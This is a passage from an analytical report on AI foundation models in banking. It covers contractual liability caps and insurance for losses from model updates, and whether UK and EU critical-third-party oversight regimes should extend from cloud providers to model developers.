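If the bank used the model's general name instead of a dated version, the developer did what the contract allowed and probably owes nothing. If the bank had a written promise that its dated version would not change, it has a good claim, but only up to the contract's liability cap.

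The cap also puts a bank at a disadvantage if it compensates every affected customer without waiting for claims. Suppose another bank with the same contract compensates only customers who claim, and just 5% do. If those 90 people include 54 who send money abroad, their compensation totals €333,000, which is within the cap. That bank could recover all of its compensation payments, while the bank that pays everyone recovers at most 7% of its costs. The developer could also refuse to reimburse payments that no court or regulator had ordered.

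National law sometimes overrides a cap on liability. English courts can strike out an unreasonable cap in a supplier's standard terms, though they seldom do so for a large company with good lawyers, and many international contracts are exempt from that control. German courts review standard terms between businesses more strictly. French law disregards a clause that deprives a company's essential obligation of its substance. Which rules apply depends on the country whose law governs the contract, and the supplier's standard terms usually specify that.

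The bank cannot pass its own exposure on to customers in the same way. The HCJP notes that the bank may limit its liability to professional clients by contract, but that consumers can challenge such a clause as unfair. If the bank counts as the manufacturer under the product liability directive, it cannot limit its liability to injured people.

### Can the bank bargain or insure?

This can be seen as an ordinary commercial problem, because a bank knows what a wrong credit decision could cost and can demand a higher cap on the supplier's liability, pay more for a better promise from the supplier, or buy insurance. The HCJP takes roughly this position. It advises banks to resist excessively broad limits on liability and to ask for compensation for harm such as reputational damage, but it gives no evidence that suppliers agree to such terms.

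The arithmetic suggests that bargaining has limits even for a large bank.

| Developer's cap | Most the bank can recover | Least the bank bears |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year's fees | €0.6 million | 93% |
| 3 years' fees | €1.8 million | 80% |
| 5 years' fees | €3.0 million | 67% |
| 15 years' fees | €9.0 million | 0% |

No sensible developer would accept the risk in the last row at the same price, because the same update reaches all its customers on the same day. If 100 banks each lost €9 million, the developer would owe €900 million to customers who together pay it €60 million a year. Refusing that risk does not prove that the developer is abusing its market power.

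The opposing view, that a few suppliers dictate the terms, is more convincing for small banks and for promises that cost the supplier little. A building society that spends €20,000 a year will probably have to accept the standard contract. If a developer won't promise even a large bank 30 days' notice of a new version, cost can't be the only reason. Banks should probably negotiate for notice, access to old versions and preserved logs, which could prevent most of the €9 million loss, before they argue about the cap.

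Insurers face the same problem of simultaneous losses. They can cover many fires because most buildings don't burn on the same day, but one bad update can produce claims from hundreds of policyholders at once. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI liabilities from policies, though AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions at that time. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

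Other insurers do sell cover for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, a start-up, launched a policy through Lloyd's of London that can pay when an AI tool performs worse than it did when the insurer first assessed it. A rise in wrongful rejections from 2% to 5% is close to the kind of decline such a policy is meant to cover. The exclusions are American and mostly optional, so a European bank may still be able to find cover, but they are a reason for the bank to check whether its existing professional and cyber policies still include AI. Reed Smith recommends a similar review because of the new product liability rules.

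Even with insurance, the bank would pay part of the loss. Large banks usually accept a high deductible, which is the amount they pay before the insurer pays anything. With a deductible of €5 million, the insurer would pay at most €4 million of the €9 million. Insurance also couldn't cover every penalty, since the FCA forbids firms to insure themselves against its fines. An insurer that knew about AI would also ask how the bank tests its credit tool, and would charge more or refuse cover if nobody ran the test every night.

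## Direct financial oversight of suppliers, and whether it should reach model developers

Fines on the bank and contracts with the developer put little pressure on the developer, but financial authorities in the EU and the UK can also directly oversee a small number of important suppliers. Neither the EU nor the UK appears to have placed a company under this oversight because of its foundation model.

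### How a supplier comes under oversight

The three European Supervisory Authorities jointly choose which suppliers to oversee under DORA, which calls them critical ICT third-party providers. ESMA's announcement *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes the first round. The authorities started from the registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts, assessed with national supervisors how critical each supplier was, and notified the ones they considered critical. Under DORA, those companies had six weeks to object before the final decision. A supplier that isn't chosen can volunteer for oversight, according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*.

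In the UK, the Treasury decides which companies become critical third parties. It usually acts on a recommendation from the regulators, though it doesn't need one, according to the FCA's *Critical third parties*. It can designate a supplier only if a failure of the supplier's services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The regulators said in their consultation that they would consider the services' importance and concentration, and other factors such as a lack of viable alternatives, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Linklaters' *UK lays out six month process to choose critical third parties* says the supplier has three months to make its case. The Treasury then has up to three more to decide and to tell the company which of its services the detailed rules will cover.

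### What overseers can demand

In the EU, each supplier's lead authority examines how well the supplier manages the risks it creates for financial firms. The authority can demand documents, inspect premises and recommend changes. DORA mentions recommendations about patches and updates, which could matter a great deal for foundation models. PayTechLaw reports that the authorities planned to start with about 30 supervisors, fewer than two for each supplier on the first list, though staff from national authorities also join the examination teams.

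The UK regulators write binding rules for critical third parties. These companies must control the risks in their supply chains, manage changes to their services safely, and map the people, technology and other companies that those services depend on. Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* also lists scenario tests, self-assessments, and incident reports that go to both the regulators and the affected firms. The regulators can order a review by an outside expert.

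| | EU, under DORA | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the supplier | The three European Supervisory Authorities | The Treasury |
| Who oversees it | One of the three, with joint examination teams | The Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA together |
| Services covered | Mainly those that support critical or important functions | Only systemic services to the financial sector |
| Main tool | Recommendations | Binding rules and directions |
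| Fines | Daily penalties for failing to cooperate | None for breaking the rules |
| Last resort | Supervisors make banks suspend or end their use of the service | Regulators restrict the supplier's services to financial firms, or ban them |

Many suppliers will fall under both the UK and EU regimes. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) notes that the UK and EU authorities have signed an agreement to coordinate and share information, so a cloud company should not have to explain the same backup system to both.

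### When a supplier refuses

A supplier can lawfully reject a recommendation under DORA. It has 60 days to tell the lead authority that it will follow the recommendation or explain why it won't. If the explanation is poor, the authority can publish the refusal, and national supervisors must warn the banks that use the supplier about the risk. The daily penalty only enforces cooperation, so it doesn't punish a supplier for declining to build, say, a second data centre.

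The UK regulators can order a critical third party to build a second data centre, but they cannot fine it for failing to do so. The Financial Services and Markets Act lets them publicly censure the company, attach conditions to its services for financial firms, or prohibit those services. A court can still punish someone who obstructs a formal investigation.

A complete ban isn't much of a threat against a supplier that thousands of firms depend on, because it would cause the disruption the regime is meant to prevent. The regulators could more plausibly stop the supplier from taking new financial customers until it fixed the problem. Censure might also hurt, since a cloud company's banking business depends on its reputation for reliability. But a fine would penalise the supplier without interrupting anyone's payments, so it's odd that the UK regime leaves fines out.

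### Who is on the lists

The European authorities published their first list, of 19 suppliers, on 18 November 2025. It includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft (Reuters, *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry*, 2025), as well as Oracle, IBM, SAP and Bloomberg, telecoms companies such as Orange and Deutsche Telekom, and consultancies such as Accenture. DORA requires a yearly update, so a second list is due around now. The total was still 19 when the UK made its first designations in July 2026, according to Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system*.

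The UK designated its first critical third parties, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, with effect from 13 July 2026. The Treasury had found that more than 65% of UK organisations relied on these four for their infrastructure (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK names Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle 'critical'*). On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, bringing the total to nine (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). BlackRock supplies investment management technology, and Form3 processes payments. The government expects the total to stay small.

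Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on the UK list or the EU's first list. Google, Microsoft and Amazon also develop foundation models, but the Treasury announced their designations as cloud providers.

### Does oversight of a cloud company reach the models it hosts?

Direct oversight covers AI models to some extent, depending on who sells the model to the bank. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to other companies' models through their clouds. If many banks buy a model this way, access to it is one of the cloud company's own services. Under DORA, the lead authority can examine that service's capacity, security and backups, as it can for any other service that supports a critical function. In the UK, oversight depends on whether the Treasury counted model access among the company's systemic services. The UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major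 technology providers* confirms that the regulators may examine only those services, but it doesn't list them.

Even where overseers can examine model access, this gives them no power over the independent developer that built the model. They can ask the cloud company how it would cope if the developer withdrew the model, because the cloud company must manage its suppliers, but they cannot ask the developer how it tests a new version.

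Google differs because it develops Gemini and also sells it to banks through Google Cloud, which both regimes already cover. An overseer worried about updates to Gemini could at least raise the matter with a company it oversees. It would have no such contact at an independent developer, even if just as many banks used that developer's model. This difference comes from how the companies are organised and has little to do with the risk to banks.

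In the hypothetical nine-hour outage, the authorities could press the cloud provider, if it is on their list, to make the failed region more reliable, but nobody oversees the developer's decision to rely on that region alone.

### Applying DORA's criteria to a developer

DORA has four criteria for deciding whether a supplier is critical. Suppose the EU has 5,000 banks, and 700 of them use one developer's model for a critical or important function, such as fraud checks. Some of the 700 have a contract with the developer, and others buy the model from a cloud company that resells it.

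| How the bank gets the model | Banks | Share of all banks | Share of bank assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly from the developer | 200 | 4% | 6% |
| From a cloud company that forwards requests to the developer's computers | 100 | 2% | 3% |
| From a cloud company that runs its own licensed copy | 400 | 8% | 15% |
| Total | 700 | 14% | 24% |

The first criterion is how a large-scale failure at the supplier would affect financial services, given how many firms use it and how large they are. A 2024 supplementary regulation sets an initial threshold of 10% of the firms of one type, by number and by assets. The developer is well over the threshold if the authorities count all 700 banks. If they miss the banks that use a licensed copy, its share is 6% of banks and 9% of assets, both below the threshold.

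Next, the authorities consider how important the dependent firms are to the financial system. The developer probably meets this criterion, because the largest banks were among the first to buy foundation models and could negotiate their own contracts.

The third criterion concerns reliance on the supplier for critical or important functions, and DORA counts indirect reliance through subcontractors. This may currently be the hardest criterion for a developer to meet. A bank whose staff use a model to draft memos does not count towards it, and UK firms rated only 7% of their AI systems as high materiality in 2026.

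Finally, the authorities ask how easily firms could replace the supplier. Several companies sell comparable models, which counts against designation. However, the hypothetical bank without a tested standby needed five weeks to replace the model the US government had withdrawn. The authorities should also consider how hard it would be for all 700 banks to switch suppliers at the same time.

### How reselling hides the dependence

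The authorities find out who depends on whom mainly from the banks' registers of contracts. A bank that buys a model from a cloud company has a contract with that company rather than the developer. But the bank must also record subcontractors that effectively underpin a critical service, so the developer should appear in the register if its own computers answer the bank's requests.

A model is harder to find in the register when a cloud company runs a licensed copy on its own machines. The developer can argue that it supplied software to the cloud company and provides no continuing service to anyone, so the bank may list only the cloud company. The register's standard categories include cloud software and data analysis but not foundation models. The dependence is even harder to see if a software vendor builds a fraud tool on a model it gets through a cloud and sells the tool to banks. The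 vendor may not tell its customers which model it uses, and may change it.

The authorities could reasonably leave out the 400 banks with a licensed copy if they were worried only about outages, because the cloud company's copy keeps running when the developer's computers fail. But if the developer releases a faulty version and the cloud company installs it, those banks are affected too, and leaving them out would undercount the banks at risk. DORA's first criterion, which refers to a large-scale operational failure, fits the outage better.

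The lead authorities could remedy this fairly easily. They already oversee the biggest resellers and can demand information from them, so they could ask each one how many EU banks use each model for important work. They could also add a field to the register for the foundation model's name. The UK could add the same field to its new register of material suppliers.

### What the Treasury, the Bank of England and the suppliers say

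In its January 2026 report on AI, the Treasury Committee asked the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. The Treasury replied in April that it was gathering evidence and expected to make its first decisions in 2026 (Regulation Tomorrow, *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services*, 2026). It also disputed that the existing framework was ineffective (Wiles, *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism*, 2026). The Treasury has since designated the main cloud companies, but no independent developer.

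In a letter setting out the Bank of England's view, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, wrote that the Treasury could designate a provider of AI services if a failure of those services would threaten financial stability. The evidence suggested that financial firms were not yet using generative AI or agents in ways that posed a risk to the whole system, but Breeden expected the risk to grow, potentially rapidly. A group of firms and officials that the Bank set up with the FCA is studying concentration among model suppliers. Another industry group, which the Bank co-chairs, has published a suggested division of security tasks between AI suppliers and financial firms, which is binding only if they adopt it in a contract.

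The FCA went further in 2024, when it wrote that the regime's concept of a service was broad enough to cover "the systemic use of a common AI model", including biased data and a lack of robustness, according to Pinsent Masons' *FCA*. Sheldon Mills, who led the FCA's review of AI in retail finance, has argued that Britain should consider regulating models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, partly because firms rely on so few technology companies, according to The Next Web's *A senior FCA official says Britain should weigh regulating AI models directly*. Regulating the models would be broader than designation because it would also cover what they tell consumers.

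Suppliers gave their views to the Treasury Committee before the first UK designations. Radmore's *AI providers respond to Treasury Committee* reports that the biggest expected to be designated as critical third parties and supported the regime, but warned against duplicating existing oversight. Some smaller companies, and some that didn't regard finance as their focus, did not expect designation. Anthropic could not easily describe finance as incidental to its business, since it told the committee about a version of Claude made for financial institutions. Meta said it had no specific strategy for financial services. Designating Meta for its open-weight models would achieve little, because a bank that has downloaded one no longer depends on Meta's service.

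### The argument for designating developers

A bank can test its own use of a model, but it can't see how other banks use the same model. If 50 banks name the same model as their fallback, an overseer could ask its developer whether it has enough computing capacity for all of them, and have it run a test. A single bank that asked would probably get only a general answer about capacity.

Individual banks, especially small ones, have little power to get information from a developer, while an overseer acting for every customer can demand the developer's recovery plans. In the Raphaels case, one competent examiner at the card processor might have found the faulty recovery plan on behalf of all the processor's clients.

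Designation would have helped most with the nine-hour outage. The UK rules would require the developer to map what its service depends on and to test severe failures, and losing its only European region is the obvious failure to test. The developer could choose its own solution. Wraight reports that Giles Hawkins, the chief legal officer of Form3, says the company runs its payment service on several clouds at once. Running a large foundation model that way would cost far more, so a developer might reasonably choose a second region of the same cloud.

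The silent update is a less certain case. The UK rules on managing changes and a European recommendation on updates could each support a demand for 30 days' notice and continued access to the old version. With that notice, the bank could have run its 1,000 test applications before the switch. Designation would not have helped with the old leaflet in the chat assistant's folder, which was the bank's own mistake, and it could not have overridden the US government's order.

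### Can resilience powers deal with wrong answers?

Critics of the proposal can object that the overseers' powers cover only the resilience of the services that a critical third party provides to UK financial firms, as the FCA's July announcement confirms. A model that answers every request promptly but misreads one payment in twenty is resilient in the ordinary sense, so those powers might not cover its errors.

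The 2024 statement about bias and robustness suggests that the FCA takes a broader view than this, and DORA lists the "quality" of a supplier's services among the things its overseers examine. No regulator has yet based an order about a model's answers on either text. An overseer would also struggle to set an accuracy standard for a general-purpose model, because an error rate that is harmless in meeting summaries may be unacceptable in credit decisions.

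The objection is right about accuracy, but it doesn't defeat the proposal. Overseers can leave the accuracy of a credit tool to the bank and still require its developer to announce changes, keep old versions available and report known faults to all its customers. These duties concern how the service runs and give each bank time to check the tool's answers for errors.

### Would banks check less?

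Both regimes leave the banks' own duties unchanged, and the UK authorities repeat this in nearly every announcement. A manager may still rely on the overseer instead of paying for another test. This is plausible because most firms already rely on their vendors' assurances.

Oversight could make things worse if it leads banks to test less. Suppose a bank's tests catch 80% of harmful updates and miss 20%. If an overseer independently stops half of the harmful updates before they reach the bank, the share that gets through falls to 10%. But if the bank then cuts its testing and catches only 50%, the share rises to 25%, which is worse than having no overseer. With these figures, oversight helps only if the bank still catches more than 60%.

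Supervisors can guard against this by asking each bank for its own test results and giving it no credit for the overseer's work. A supervisor who accepted the developer's designation as evidence of a bank's diligence would repeat TSB's mistake of accepting SABIS's assurances. A small bank with no real means of testing a model gains the most from direct oversight, because it has little testing of its own to cut back.

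### Would designation protect the largest developers?

Designation could become a mark of quality. Wraight reports that 40% of firms in the 2026 survey called concerns about information security and operational resilience a major constraint on using third-party AI, a larger share than for any other constraint. A purchasing department with those concerns might prefer a developer overseen by the Bank of England to a newcomer without that oversight. More banks would then depend on the same few models. PYMNTS's article on a UK review of AI in finance reports a related worry that such concentration could shift market power from financial firms to technology companies.

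The UK rules try to prevent this by forbidding a critical third party to suggest that the regulators endorse it or that firms gain an advantage by choosing it. But even if sales staff follow that rule, buyers will still know which companies have been designated. On the other hand, a designated company has to pay for extra tests and reports that a small rival doesn't need. Under DORA, a bank may also use a critical supplier from outside the EU only if the supplier sets up an EU subsidiary within 12 months of designation. OpenAI and Anthropic already have Irish companies, so this requirement would be less of a burden for them than for a new entrant that grew quickly.

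The market for models has also been less concentrated than the market for cloud computing. In the 2024 survey, the top three companies accounted for 73% of the cloud suppliers that firms reported and 44% of the model suppliers, according to CMS's *BoE/FCA*. This difference was a fair reason for the Treasury to start with cloud providers, but the top three model suppliers' share had risen so quickly that it is a poor reason to ignore developers now. The Treasury need not wait for a developer to reach Amazon's size, since Form3 is already on the list and is far smaller than the four cloud providers.

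A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2024) raises the possibility that the UK regime is regulatory overreach, because critical third parties may sell services that are not specific to finance. This concern applies strongly to foundation models. If the PRA told a developer to keep each old version running for a year, the developer would have to reserve computers for it, and hospitals and schools might pay higher prices for a delay that only banks wanted. The regulators could limit the effect by asking only for a separate, slower update schedule for financial customers, who would pay for it.

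The British government might gain access to developers through another law before the Treasury designates them. According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), the government proposed an addition to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in October 2026 that would give it wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. If Parliament passes it, the Treasury may feel less need to designate developers for finance. But officials testing models for national security risks would probably not check whether a building society had 30 days' notice of an update.
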